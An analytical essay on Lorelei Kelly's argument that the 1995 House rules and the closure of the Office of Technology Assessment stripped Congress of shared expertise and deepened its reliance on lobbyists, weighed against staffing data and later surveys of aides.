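# Lorelei Kelly on how Congress lost its expertise in science and technology

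## What Congress had before 1995 and what it gave up

Lorelei Kelly is a former congressional staffer who later worked at the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, and at Georgetown University. Kelly argues that the US Congress dismantled its own shared expertise in 1995 and has relied on lobbyists and party leaders for knowledge since. Kelly's main paper on the subject, *Congress' Wicked Problem* (2012), draws on dozens of interviews with people who knew the old system first-hand.

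The word "shared" matters because Congress has never been short of employees, but most of them work for a single member. These personal staff answer letters, help constituents deal with federal agencies and brief the member on whatever comes to a vote, so few of them can specialize. The House of Representatives had 7,390 personal staff in 1994 (Brookings, 2017), about 45 percent of whom worked in offices back home (Brookings, *House Staff Based in District Offices*, 2017). Committee staff work on one committee's subjects, such as agriculture or the armed forces, and can spend years on them. Members who sit on other committees get much less help from them. The House had 2,147 committee staff in 1993 (Ornstein, Mann and colleagues, *Vital Statistics on Congress*, 2013).

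Before 1995, four support agencies worked for Congress as a whole. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), then called the General Accounting Office, audits and evaluates existing programs. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' questions, usually fast. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what legislation would cost. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced long, technical studies of science and technology. CRS can give its answer only to the member who asked, while OTA had to make its findings known to all members, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*.

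### The Office of Technology Assessment

OTA grew out of complaints that Congress relied on the executive branch for technical advice. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees judging a scientific program had to rely on the scientists who had thought it up and who would spend the money. For the rest of the decade, Representative Emilio Daddario, who chaired a House science subcommittee, looked for a source of technical advice that did not answer to the president. In the House debate of 1972, Representative Chuck Mosher told colleagues that they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* collects these speeches, along with some members' objection, which never went away, that CRS or GAO could do the job for less.

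The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 tasked the new office with providing "early indications" of the good and bad effects of technologies. It also put the office under a board of six senators and six representatives. Each group was split evenly between the majority and the minority so that neither party could control the board, and the chair passed between the chambers every two years. The director sat on the board without a vote.

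OTA's budget rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Kelly puts the staff at about 200, though the true size is a little uncertain. The law capped OTA's own employees at 143 from fiscal 1985 on, and the Congressional Research Service suspects that the higher totals of the 1990s, which peaked at 210 in 1993, include contractors. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents over its life.

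A study normally began with a request from a committee chair, acting alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also request one, as could the director after consulting the board. The statute did not require requests from both parties, although Nancy Lubin, a former OTA project director, told Kelly that every report needed a request from both a Democrat and a Republican. The bipartisan check came from the board, which had to confirm the project.

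Staff then assembled outside experts, hired contractors for parts of the analysis and set up working groups with academics and other interested parties. OTA staff and outsiders formally reviewed a draft. After the director approved the report, the board reviewed it and authorized its release. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*, the requesting committee received the full text, every member of Congress received a summary, and the public could then read the report. The process took 18 to 24 months. In the meantime, OTA staff testified at hearings, gave briefings and wrote shorter memoranda. Kelly suggests that much of their everyday value came from explaining technical material to legislators face to face.

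The reports set out the advantages and drawbacks of each option without telling Congress which to choose. Lubin recalls that they avoided a "bottom line" and stated what the authors did not know. OTA deliberately made no recommendations, because doing so would have meant taking a side in a dispute within its own board. The engineer Jon Peha gave a practical reason as well in 2006, when he compared OTA with the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the government. The Academies usually bring experts together to agree on a recommendation, but many members of Congress would rather have a trustworthy account of their choices and make up their own minds.

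### Legislative service organizations

Members of Congress have long formed caucuses, informal groups built around a cause, a region or a shared ideology. From 1979 the House required any caucus that drew on members' office budgets or used House office space to register as a legislative service organization (LSO). Members of an LSO pooled part of their office budgets to hire staff for the group. By the end of 1994, 28 LSOs employed a total of 96 staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Organizations* (2017), and 16 of them had rooms in House buildings.

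The Democratic Study Group was the best known of them. Moderate and liberal House Democrats founded it in 1959 to counter the conservative southern Democrats who then chaired many of the committees. It hired researchers and set up its own whip system, a network of members who counted and rounded up votes. The House did much of its business in secret at the time, so even knowing what was coming to the floor was worth paying for. The group's fact sheets gave the background of a bill, the amendments to expect, and the arguments for and against. They reached members' offices by internal mail first thing in the morning.

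Members funded the Democratic Study Group with dues from their office budgets. Anyone could subscribe, and Kelly reports that more than 50 Republicans did so at the peak. In 1993 the group had 18 full-time employees and a budget of $1.6 million. In a 1977 survey by a House commission, 37 percent of members and 66 percent of legislative assistants said they relied heavily on its material for bills scheduled for the floor. Kelly overstates this finding somewhat by applying the 66 percent to all legislative staff. The group was never neutral in the way OTA tried to be. Its founders wanted to win votes, and it also published critiques of administration policy, but Republicans found it useful because it described bills well.

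Two smaller LSOs matter to Kelly's account. The Arms Control and Foreign Policy Caucus had 135 to 150 members from both parties and both chambers, with a professional staff of four or five. Every Friday the staff called their contacts in leadership, committee and personal offices and used what they learned to write a guide to the coming week, ready for Monday morning. They also wrote longer papers on the effects of weapons programs. The Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, which began in 1976, helped committees follow a House rule requiring them to consider the long-range effects of policy. In 1984 its subjects included water policy, biotechnology and the merging of computers with telecommunications.

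### What changed in 1995

Republicans won the House in November 1994, and in January 1995 Newt Gingrich became Speaker, the chamber's presiding officer and the leader of its majority. The changes that Kelly groups together were made in different ways.

The House of Representatives abolished its LSOs on the first day of the new Congress. Section 222 of *H. Res. 6* (1995), the resolution that set the chamber's rules for the next two years, prohibited "the establishment or continuation of any legislative service organization". The ban took effect immediately because a House rule needs neither a Senate vote nor the president's signature. LSOs had to stop spending and vacate their offices by January 31. Of the 28 groups, 23 reorganized, 15 as "congressional member organizations" under new regulations and eight as informal groups. A congressional member organization could not have employees, office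 space or public money of its own, though a member could still lend it an aide.

Section 101(a) of the same resolution required the House to cut its committee staff by at least one third from the previous Congress.

OTA lasted until the autumn because it had its own statute and both chambers had to agree to stop funding it. They did so in the fiscal 1996 appropriations act, which provided $3.6 million to close the office. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who chaired OTA's board, tried to move most of its money and analysts into CRS. Representative Henry Hyde, who supported the idea, said it would cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee opposed the transfer, saying it would harm CRS, and the transfer never happened. OTA closed on September 29, 1995, according to its own *The OTA Legacy*. Congress never repealed the 1972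 act, so the office still exists in law but has no money or staff.

How much staff Congress lost depends heavily on whom one counts. *Caucus Secrets*, an editorial in the Capitol Hill newspaper Roll Call, gives the broadest total, which covers House staff and joint House-Senate staff. The Congressional Research Service (2016) counted House staff from telephone directories but estimated the staff in members' offices from a sample of 45 offices (Congressional Research Service 2015). Its estimate shows a steeper fall in personal staff than the Brookings figures do.

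| Staff covered | Before | After | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committee staff | 2,147 (1993) | 1,266 (1995) | −41% | Ornstein and colleagues |
| House personal staff | 7,390 (1994) | 7,186 (1995) | −3% | Brookings |
| House personal staff, estimated from a sample | 7,284 (1994) | 6,502 (1995) | −11% | Congressional Research Service |
| Personal staff in House district offices | 3,335 (1994) | 3,459 (1995) | +4% | Brookings |
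| All House staff | 1994 | 1996 | −12% | Congressional Research Service |
| House and joint staff | 16,939 | 15,215 | −10% | Roll Call |
| LSO staff | 96 | 0 | −100% | Congressional Research Service |
| OTA staff | about 200 | 0 | −100% | Kelly |

Representative Bill Pascrell, a New Jersey Democrat, has written that staff was cut by one third. That was the minimum cut H. Res. 6 set for House committees, and they cut far more. But the House workforce as a whole shrank by only roughly a tenth, and personal staff in the Senate hardly changed, going from 4,200 in 1994 to 4,247 in 1995.

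According to the Brookings figures, committees lost 881 people and members' Washington offices lost 328, while members' district offices gained 124. OTA and the LSOs together employed fewer than 300. Kelly's paper gives most of its pages to those two, which were the most fully shared parts of the system, but the committees lost more specialists. Roll Call reports that GAO also shrank, but doesn't give a figure. CRS survived, though Kelly writes that a reorganization that year consolidated its subject areas.

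### The new majority's case

The first reason given for the cuts was to save money. Dick Armey, the House majority leader, told the chamber that cutting committee staff by a third would save about $40 million a year and that ending support for "28 special-interest caucuses" would save another $5 million. Republicans put the total savings from their staff reductions at $206 million a year. Those caucuses, the LSOs, accounted for only 2 to 3 percent of that total, so saving money was probably not the only reason the House abolished them on its opening day.

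Accountability was a better argument for abolishing LSOs. They spent public money without following the spending rules that bound members and committees. In 1993 Representative Pat Roberts of Kansas said that over ten years members had put more than $34 million into LSOs, which had reported spending only $26.8 million, and that about $7.7 million had "simply disappeared". Roberts was comparing two sets of records, and critics complained at the time that LSOs filed their reports late or incomplete, so bad paperwork may explain some of the gap. Either way, it was a poor record for publicly funded bodies. The Democratic majority responded that August with stricter rules, which moved LSO finances into the House Finance Office and applied House ethics rules to LSO employees from January 1994 (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*,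 2023). LSOs were abolished one year later, before anyone could tell much about whether the new rules had worked. The official explanation of section 222 in the Congressional Record (1995) still focuses on accounting for the funds.

Republicans also said that LSOs acted for special interests. In 1981 the Better Government Association, a watchdog group, found that some caucuses took money from lobbies and that one had taken it from foreign governments. The House then barred LSOs from accepting outside funds, starting in 1983, but several kept close ties to private foundations. In a 1995 brief, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called LSOs "official proxies for outside special interest groups". The 1995 ban on LSOs did not clearly end outside influence. Some LSO staff moved to nonprofit organizations that did the same research from outside Congress, and Roll Call later complained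 that lobbyists were courting members by supporting the caucuses' foundations, while the caucuses' staffing had become harder to trace than before 1995.

Opponents thought the ban was really meant to give leaders more control. More than 150 members of the Democratic Study Group signed a letter to Gingrich calling it an attempt to "censor opposing views". David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat and former chair of the group, said that centralized power was tolerable but that "centralizing information is a very dangerous thing", because it lets leaders ration what members know. These Democrats had an interest in saying so, since the ban took away the new minority's main source of research. But some political scientists have agreed that ending the LSOs was in keeping with Gingrich's wider effort to concentrate authority in the party leadership.

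Critics of OTA mainly argued that it duplicated work other agencies could do. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the appropriations bill in the House, praised OTA's professionals but said that CRS and GAO, which had their own science staff, "can do the same thing". Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, that CRS was busy answering members' requests, and that both were likely to face cuts themselves. Later events supported Inouye on this point, since GAO didn't produce a technology assessment until 2002, and then only as a pilot project after Congress had set money aside for it.

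The complaints about speed and bias had more merit. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that OTA's reports often arrived well after the decisions they concerned. That is a fair worry when a study takes two years and the House faces election every two years. Conservatives also distrusted OTA's work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. A 1984 Heritage paper accused OTA staff of setting out to discredit the plan, but also praised the office's quality controls and said it performed "an important function for Congress". Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, answered much later that OTA had doubted the shield because the technology would not work as claimed.

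Kelly's 2012 paper mentions the duplication charge against OTA and quotes the Heritage brief on LSOs, but it does not go into the missing money or the 1993 reforms. In an endnote, Kelly concedes that the LSO controversy is important and "not thoroughly covered", and lists the allegations as waste, fraud, conflict of interest and "other improprieties".

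## Kelly's argument in 2011 and 2012

Kelly made an early version of the argument in *Dumb by Design*, a post on HuffPost's platform for outside contributors. Kelly refers to Thanksgiving as "last week" and to the failure of the congressional "super committee" on the budget, which dates the post to about the end of November 2011. Newt Gingrich was then rising in the polls for the Republican presidential nomination. Kelly wrote that the House rules of January 1995 had made Congress "dumb -- on purpose", that the effects had shown in the August 2011 fight over the debt ceiling, and that neither party had replaced the lost staff.

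Other writers made the same charge. *Gingrich Said To Be Pro-Science but Anti-Expertise* (2012), from the Federation of American Scientists, listed Kelly's post alongside several similar pieces. In one, a New York Times blog post, Bruce Bartlett wrote that expert staff had been an obstacle to Gingrich's "grandiose schemes" and that Gingrich had set out to remove it. Kelly's HuffPost post gives no direct evidence of this motive, such as a memo or a participant's recollection. Kelly also counts OTA among the losses from the January rules, but those rules did not close it.

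*Congress' Wicked Problem* is more careful about motive. Kelly calls the power-grab explanation "the conventional wisdom" and supports it by noting that members who had lost other sources of information came to depend on the Speaker's office. That is consistent with a power grab but doesn't prove one, because leaders can benefit from a change they made for other reasons, and Republicans gave other reasons in 1995.

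The paper came out on December 4, 2012, according to the New America Foundation's press release, *Congress Severely Lacking in Staff, Bipartisan Expertise* (2012). Reuters published a companion article by Kelly, "Why Congress Can't Deliberate", the same day. Kelly wrote that Congress "cannot have nuanced deliberations or make knowledgeable judgments", in a passage quoted in the Carnegie Corporation's *Why Congress Can't Deliberate* (2015). Carnegie, a grant-making foundation, supported the paper and Smart Congress, Kelly's project to bring outside expertise to legislators, according to Nicholas's *Tools to Help Congress Think for Itself* (2015).

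Kelly concludes in the paper that Congress is "incapacitated and obsolete" more than it is corrupt. She thinks the public is making the fundamental attribution error, blaming people's character for behavior that their situation explains. Voters could replace corrupt members, but if members decide badly because nobody helps them sort what they receive, their replacements will do no better until Congress changes how it works. Kelly considers this the more hopeful diagnosis because a situation is easier to fix than character.

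Kelly's evidence consists of dozens of interviews with current and former members and staff, and case histories of OTA, three LSOs that the House abolished and two groups that survived the 1995 rules. Kelly says the study is not exhaustive and is meant to start a discussion. Kelly does not explain how the interviewees were selected. Several of those quoted by name had worked for OTA, the Democratic Study Group or CRS, and many of the sharpest remarks about the Congress of 2012 are anonymous.

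### From lost staff to reliance on lobbyists

Kelly begins with the volume of material that members' offices receive. In 2009 they received 500 to more than 1,000 percent more mail than at the start of the decade, and they also had to deal with fact sheets, petitions and commercially sponsored analysis. Kelly distinguishes all this information from knowledge, which Kelly defines as information that someone has reviewed, compared with the alternatives and put in context. One House chief of staff told Kelly to "stop sending me clickable links" and asked for context and expert judgment instead.

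According to Kelly, a member deciding whether to support a colleague's bill needs to know whether an earlier Congress considered the same bill, what has changed since, and where the wording came from. The member also needs the best estimates of the bill's effects, and needs to know what it would mean giving up, whether the Senate is working on something similar, and how constituents would react. Most of the answers exist, but finding them and judging which to trust takes time and experience. Kelly reports that young aides use search engines and Wikipedia every day to get a basic grasp of an issue.

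Before 1995, shared staff did much of this work. Kelly writes that the three remaining support agencies are valuable but have too few experts, are formal and academic, and mostly wait for someone to ask. Staff complained to Kelly that Congress uses the agencies' information "to justify not inform", meaning to defend positions members already hold.

The expertise that Congress does have is also unevenly spread. Kelly describes this as information asymmetry, a term economists use when one side of a deal knows more than the other. Committees receive most of the expert help, while personal offices improvise. Aides in the district offices get the least, although they talk to constituents the most. Kelly sees a similar imbalance in legislative work. Authorization, in which members debate what a program should do, has withered, while appropriations, in which they decide how much to spend, gets far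 more attention from inside and outside Congress.

A short-staffed office tends to rely on material that arrives ready to use. Lobbyists are good at supplying it because, as Kelly puts it, they "know precisely when to engage within the policy process". Kelly contrasts them with the campaign around *Kony 2012*, an online video about the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony. Millions of people watched it, but Kelly could find little effect on policy by the end of 2012. Aides can use a lobbyist's memo to decide which amendment to support, which they can't do with a video's view count.

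Kelly gave the National Rifle Association, the gun-rights group, as another example in The Atlantic in March 2013. According to a student's summary on a Claremont Colleges class blog, *Increasing Interest Group Influence and its Ramifications on Congressional Decisionmaking* (2013), the association sends representatives to live in the states and districts it wants to influence. Members of Congress then hear its case as the voice of their own constituents, and the association has much more money than an ordinary constituent.

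Turnover makes the dependence worse. A Senate committee aide told Kelly that "K Street likes to see us burn out", referring to Washington's lobbying firms by their traditional address. The firms then hire the aides at twice the salary and gain everything they have learned, while Congress has to train replacements who need more outside help. Kelly also cites the Sunlight Foundation, an open-government advocacy group, which attributed lobbyists' influence to money in politics and the loss of long-serving staff. Kelly accepts both explanations but gives at least as much weight to the loss of the shared staff who had helped members cooperate.

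Party leaders gain too, because members without their own sources depend on the leadership for "talking points", the short arguments that parties send them. One former House communications aide told Kelly that these were often "bizarre" and followed whatever had been on the previous night's talk shows. Another former aide described an "information cartel" in which information was a commodity or a weapon. Kelly also says that leaders punish members who share knowledge. This would explain why Democrats did not restore the old system when they won back the House, because by then their own leaders benefited from its absence.

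Kelly also describes a social loss. The political scientist Robert Putnam distinguishes "bonding" ties within a group from "bridging" ties between groups. Kelly argues that the shared staff gave Congress bridging ties by bringing together members and aides who cared about the same issue, whatever their party. By 2012, Kelly writes, none of the ideological caucuses was bipartisan.

Kelly objects to the imbalance in lobbying, not to lobbying itself. Kelly points out that the Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and quotes Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, who said the challenge was to make lobbying part of "a balanced dialogue". In the HuffPost post, Kelly compared public-interest and corporate lobbying to "Goldilocks vs. Godzilla" and noted that lobbyists had spent $3.51 billion in the previous year. In later comments on oversight of the National Security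 Agency, Kelly asked for unbiased experts, "not just industry lobbyists or partisan think tank analysts".

### The Stop Online Piracy Act

The paper's main technology example is the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a House bill that would have allowed court orders to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. The Senate had a similar bill, the Protect IP Act. Sponsors withdrew both in January 2012 after millions of internet users protested.

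Kelly asks how Congress came to write SOPA, a bill that served "such a narrow slice" of the people it affected, but takes no position on whether it deserved to fail. Kelly argues that news coverage, which mostly described a fight between the recording industry and Google, left out the millions of users who joined in and didn't explain why no technologists were in the room when the bill was drafted. Congress heard from experts only at the end, through a protest, when members could do little except drop the bill. Kelly wanted a wider range of experts to take part while the text could still change.

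The SOPA case is a good illustration of expertise arriving too late, but Kelly does not trace who supplied the bill's wording or show that members would have listened to a technologist. The case is also hard to reconcile with Kelly's account of where expertise is found. SOPA's sponsor, Lamar Smith, chaired the House Judiciary Committee, and Kelly calls committees "deep pools of knowledge". Either the committee lacked technical knowledge, in which case the shortage went beyond personal offices, or it had the knowledge and its chairman wanted the bill anyway. More staff would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

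### The Republican Study Committee and the Heritage Foundation

The Republican Study Committee, a caucus of conservative House members, shows what an organized group could still do after 1995. It found a way to pool money from members' offices and by 2012 had about a dozen staff. Kelly reports that they had congressional email addresses, which was an advantage because many aides ignored messages from senders they didn't know. They could also help allies get around the rules that make it hard for outsiders to book a room or announce an event. The group wrote its own annual budget proposal and had ten years of searchable bulletins on legislation. Kelly thinks it had learned from the Democratic Study Group and improved on it.

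Much of its research came from the Heritage Foundation, the think tank that had attacked LSOs in 1995. Heritage had offices on both sides of Capitol Hill and offered charts that an aide could download and enlarge for a member to use on the House floor. Edwin Feulner, the first executive director of the Republican Study Committee, later ran Heritage for many years. A former House aide told Kelly that Heritage provided extra staff and research papers and had even paid for lunch at members' meetings. The aide called this "outsourced policy". By 2010 Heritage itself regretted the loss of the LSOs.

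The Congressional Human Rights Caucus also lost its pooled staff budget in 1995, and it kept going by taking on a fellow from the American Political Science Association to run it. The caucus stayed bipartisan even with this outside help, and in 2008 the House turned it into an official commission. Kelly suggests that human rights may have been an easier subject to agree on because most of the people affected were not American. The Republican Study Committee, by contrast, limited the information shared at its meetings to dues-paying Republicans.

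These two cases support Kelly's point that outside organizations filled the gap left by the LSOs. They also show that the 1995 rule was not the only obstacle to shared staff. Members who wanted such help badly enough and had a well-funded ally found a way to get it. Kelly notes that the Progressive Caucus, a group of liberal Democrats, was trying something similar in 2012 on a far smaller scale.

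### What Kelly means by a "wicked problem"

The paper's title takes the term "wicked problem" from planning theory, but Kelly uses it in an unusual sense. For Kelly, a wicked problem is one that the people who caused it must also solve, in this case citizens and elected leaders. By contrast, Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that social problems are wicked because they have no "definitive and objective answers", since people disagree about what is fair and what counts as the public good. Planners also have no clear way to tell when such a problem is solved, and few chances to learn by trial and error.

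Kelly's definition is closer to one feature of the "super wicked" problems that Levin, Cashore and colleagues describe in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (2012). The people trying to solve such a problem also help cause it, as with climate change, where everyone trying to reduce emissions also produces some. The other three features are that time is running out, that no central authority is strong enough to act, and that governments keep putting off the burden. The article appeared online in May 2012, seven months before Kelly's paper. Kelly's endnotes cite neither work, so the source of the definition is unclear.

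The difference affects what we can expect experts to do. If Congress's problems are wicked in Rittel and Webber's sense, members can use better evidence to see what they would be giving up, but not to determine which choice is right. Kelly often seems to accept this, for example in praising OTA for laying out trade-offs. Elsewhere Kelly goes much further, equating high-quality knowledge with the scientific method and suggesting that more of it would bring members to cooperate. Kelly's own definition also raises a more practical difficulty, because the party leaders who benefit from the present system would have to help change it.

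### What Kelly recommends

In 2011 Kelly's answer was mostly local. The HuffPost post proposed groups of experts in each congressional district, connected by social-network technology, who would advise their own member. Part of the reasoning was political: a member has more reason to listen to an expert who is also a constituent. The 2012 paper keeps this idea and adds repairs to Congress itself:

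- restore the budgets for congressional staff and the support agencies
- consider creating a new OTA
- let caucuses pool money and hire staff again
- publish CRS reports that are not confidential, and fill its senior specialist posts with subject experts who have no administrative duties
- keep up standing relationships with universities and other bodies whose research Congress has supported

Universities would not have to wait for Congress to act. Ethics rules limit how members and their staff may ask for expert help, but Kelly says nothing similar stops a university from offering it. Kelly also points to models in the states. New Jersey's legislature has a group of shared experts on call, Delaware's borrows students from nearby universities, and Arizona State University runs a "Decision Theater" that lays out choices for policymakers.

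Kelly introduces most of these proposals with "could" and doesn't rank them or estimate their cost. The New America Foundation's press release emphasized better technology and outside experts without a financial conflict of interest. These were the easiest proposals to start without a vote in Congress, but they are the least like the in-house staff whose loss the paper describes.

### Testing the reasoning

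The bodies that Kelly groups together met different needs. The Democratic Study Group's fact sheets helped members who had to vote the next day. An OTA study could do that only if someone had requested it long before, and OTA's quicker briefings covered only science and technology. Reviving OTA would therefore restore only part of what Kelly says Congress lost. It would also do little to counter lobbyists' timing, which is their main advantage in Kelly's account. Pooled caucus staff would counter it better but would be less neutral.

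Kelly also faults the surviving agencies for being slow, for waiting to be asked and for not making recommendations that take politics into account. These criticisms largely apply to OTA as well, and they would apply to a new office built on the same model.

Some of Kelly's examples of failure have little to do with missing knowledge, such as the near failure to raise the debt ceiling in 2011 and the 2010 delay of the New START nuclear arms treaty during a dispute over taxes and unemployment. In both cases the parties wanted different things and used a deadline to get them. A better briefing might not have changed that, though Kelly could answer that members with more ties across party lines would have reached a deal sooner.

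Patashnik (2019), in *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis*, objects more broadly that many critics of Congress judge it against a "hyper-rational, apolitical model" that even executive agencies don't follow. This objection only partly applies to Kelly. Kelly describes an ideal in which members gather the best information, compare the options and carry out the best one, but also wants members to know how people at home will receive a bill, and admires the Democratic Study Group, which was trying to win votes.

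The interviews are good evidence of how the old system worked day to day and what insiders missed about it. Their more basic limit is that they cannot measure how much the 1995 changes increased reliance on lobbyists, because email, round-the-clock news, fundraising and party conflict were changing Congress at the same time. People who worked for a body that Congress abolished are also likely to remember it fondly.

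Some of the evidence in the paper points to earlier causes. Bill Goold, who worked in the House for 30 years, told Kelly that power had been moving from ordinary members to party leaders since the mid-1970s, when the Democratic Study Group was active and OTA was just getting started. Kelly also traces the parties' professional message operations to Dick Gephardt, the Democratic majority leader, in the early 1990s. This evidence suggests that the 1995 rules sped up a change already under way, and Kelly writes in one passage that they "accelerated a trend" toward messaging and reliance on lobbyists.

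## How the argument stands up to data and critics

Paul Glastris and Haley Sweetland Edwards took up Kelly's argument in "The Big Lobotomy", a 2014 article in the political magazine Washington Monthly. They credited Kelly with calling the cuts a "self-lobotomy", but went further than Kelly on motive. They argued that Republicans wanted to dismantle federal programs and cut the committee staff and analysts who knew those programs best because they would have resisted. They also pointed out that the cuts did not shrink the government. Real federal spending grew by 50 percent after 1995.

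Glastris and Edwards also compared the House's resources with those of the people lobbying it. In 2010, the House had 7,000 to 8,000 staff and spent $1.37 billion. Corporations and special interests spent $2.6 billion on lobbying that year and employed 12,000 registered lobbyists.

This comparison gives a rough sense of scale, but the two sums cover different things. Lobbyists also work on senators and executive agencies, and much of the House's money pays for constituent service, which has little to do with policy research. The lobbying figure leaves out other forms of influence, and Kelly had put lobbying in the same year at $3.51 billion. We also can't tell from a single year whether the gap widened after 1995, or whether members relied on lobbyists because they were short of staff.

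The article's more direct example is a House bill to exempt many derivatives trades from new financial rules. The New York Times had reported that more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected Citigroup's recommendations, and that lawmakers had copied two crucial paragraphs almost word for word. Kelly never traced the wording of SOPA in this way. But the derivatives bill came from a committee, and Kelly says committees are where expertise in Congress is deepest. The bill passed the House 292 to 122. Members may have used Citigroup's text because they had nobody to write their own, or because they agreed with it.

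### Where the staff went

*House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) gives the longest continuous count of House staff. Petersen, a specialist at CRS, used the agency's method of counting staff listed in telephone directories. Until 2019, this method relied on samples for members' offices.

| House staff | 1977 | 1994 | 1995 | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committees | 1,891 | 1,947 | 1,258 | 1,508 | 1,170 |
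| Members' offices | 6,556 | 7,284 | 6,502 | 7,213 | 6,680 |
| Party leadership | 62 | 112 | 125 | 228 | 188 |
| Officers and officials | 271 | 521 | 818 | 878 | 1,190 |
| Total, including commissions | 8,831 | 9,891 | 8,724 | 9,867 | 9,247 |

Committees lost 35 percent of their staff in 1995, regained some of it by 2010, and then lost 338 jobs, which left them below their 1995 level. From 1994 to 2023, committee staff fell by 40 percent, while leadership staff grew by 68 percent and the staff of officers such as the Clerk and the Chief Administrative Officer more than doubled. The House employed only about 7 percent fewer people in 2023 than in 1994, but far fewer of them worked on the subjects that committees cover.

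Part of the recent decline may come from a change in method. From 2020, Petersen counted people with two House jobs only once, which removed about 250 names a year.

Some of the decline came before Gingrich became Speaker in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch Staffing, 1954-2007* dates the fall in congressional staff to the early 1990s. By Petersen's counts, House committee staff fell from 2,233 in 1992 to 1,947 in 1994, when Democrats held the majority.

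Petersen's figures contradict one claim in "The Big Lobotomy". Glastris and Edwards wrote that nearly all the growth in members' staff since the late 1990s had gone to district offices. By Petersen's estimate, district staff fell from 3,657 in 1994 to 2,973 in 2023, while members' Washington staff rose slightly from 3,628 to 3,707.

The Senate's workforce, meanwhile, grew. Congressional Research Service's *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (2023) puts it at 4,916 in 1987 and 6,019 in 2022.

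The support agencies shrank sharply in the 1990s and more slowly afterwards. Glastris and Edwards count 6,166 researchers working for Congress in 1993 and just over 4,000 in 2011. GAO, an auditing agency, accounts for nearly all of that loss, so the cuts probably did more harm to oversight than to Congress's grasp of new technology. According to Brookings' *Staffs of Congressional Support Agencies, FY1946* (2017), GAO fell from 3,252 staff in 2004 to 2,989 in 2015 and CRS from 729 to 609, while CBO stayed at about 235.

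More recent figures are hard to find. Brookings updated *Vital Statistics on Congress*, the dataset that Ornstein and colleagues used, in April 2026, but its staff tables still end in 2015 or 2016. Writers also make mistakes with the older numbers. In *Eight Solutions to Unstick Congress*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Kornberg and Whitehead (2026) restate much of Kelly's case and say that House committee staff fell by 35 percent between 1997 and 2015. Petersen counted 1,277 staff in 1997 and 1,255 in 2015, a fall of 2 percent. A 35 percent drop matches the fall between 1994 and 1995, so Kornberg and Whitehead may have the wrong dates.

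Glastris and Edwards cite a 2009 Sunlight Foundation estimate that aides earned about a third less than they could in the private sector. They also cite a Washington Times analysis, which found that 82 percent of Senate aides and 70 percent of House aides hired in 2005 had left by 2012. Goldschmidt (2017), in *State of the Congress*, reports that for at least a decade no type of job in a committee or personal office had a median tenure above four years. These figures fit Kelly's picture of aides who burn out and leave for lobbying firms. But none of them goes back before 1995, so we can't use them to judge whether turnover got worse, and the counts of departures don't separate out the aides who became lobbyists.

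### What senior aides say they lack

Kathy Goldschmidt worked for the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional offices. Between August and October 2016 the foundation invited more than 1,900 senior aides in members' personal offices to take an online survey. It received 206 replies and used 184 of them, a response rate of 9.5 percent. About 130 people answered the questions on how well Congress works. Republicans and Democrats replied in almost equal numbers, and four in five respondents worked in the House.

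Goldschmidt asked aides how important various things were to the working of their chamber and how satisfied they were with them. In the most often quoted result, 81 percent of the aides who answered said access to "high-quality, nonpartisan, policy expertise" inside the legislative branch was very important, and 24 percent were very satisfied with it.

| What Congress needs | Very important | Very satisfied | Somewhat satisfied | Dissatisfied |
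|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff knowledge and skills | 83% | 15% | 40% | 33% |
| Nonpartisan expertise | 81% | 24% | 44% | 19% |
| Time and resources for members to consider policy | 67% | 6% | 18% | 62% |
| Technology | 60% | 6% | 23% | 52% |

The full answers support Kelly's argument less than the headline does. Another 44 percent were somewhat satisfied with their access to expertise, so about two thirds were satisfied to some degree and only 19 percent were dissatisfied. Respondents were much less satisfied with the time and resources members have to think about policy, and an office can have a good CRS report but lack the time to read it.

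Goldschmidt and Kelly wrote about the survey together in Good Authority, a political science site. They reported the gap between "very important" and "very satisfied" but left out the people who were somewhat satisfied. They also argued that Congress had 45 percent fewer expert staff than in the 1970s and held about half as many hearings as in the 1990s, while each member had gained constituents. They were more careful about the remedy, conceding that better knowledge might not make Congress more popular with voters.

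The survey isn't an independent test of Kelly's ideas, because it grew out of the Resilient Democracy Coalition, a project Kelly helped run, and Goldschmidt thanks Kelly for inventing the concept behind it. One in ten aides replied, so it may also overrepresent people with complaints. Goldschmidt says the results strictly represent only those who answered.

The foundation repeated the questions in two later surveys. *State of the Congress 2022* (Goldschmidt, 2022) is based on a survey of 128 aides the foundation had picked as respected "institutionalists". *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) is based on 138 responses from about 2,700 people invited in late 2023, a response rate of 5 percent. The share who were very satisfied with access to nonpartisan expertise rose from 12 percent in 2022 to 32 percent in 2023, according to The Fulcrum's *Staffers say Congress needs improvement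 and more bipartisanship*.

Goldschmidt credits the House's modernization effort for the improvement. But a change in who answered could explain much of it, since the earlier respondents were hand-picked veterans. The 2023 percentages also leave out people who were neutral or had no opinion. Recalculating the 2016 result the same way raises it from 24 percent to about 28 percent, which is close to the 2023 figure. With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance.

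### The missing link to lobbyists

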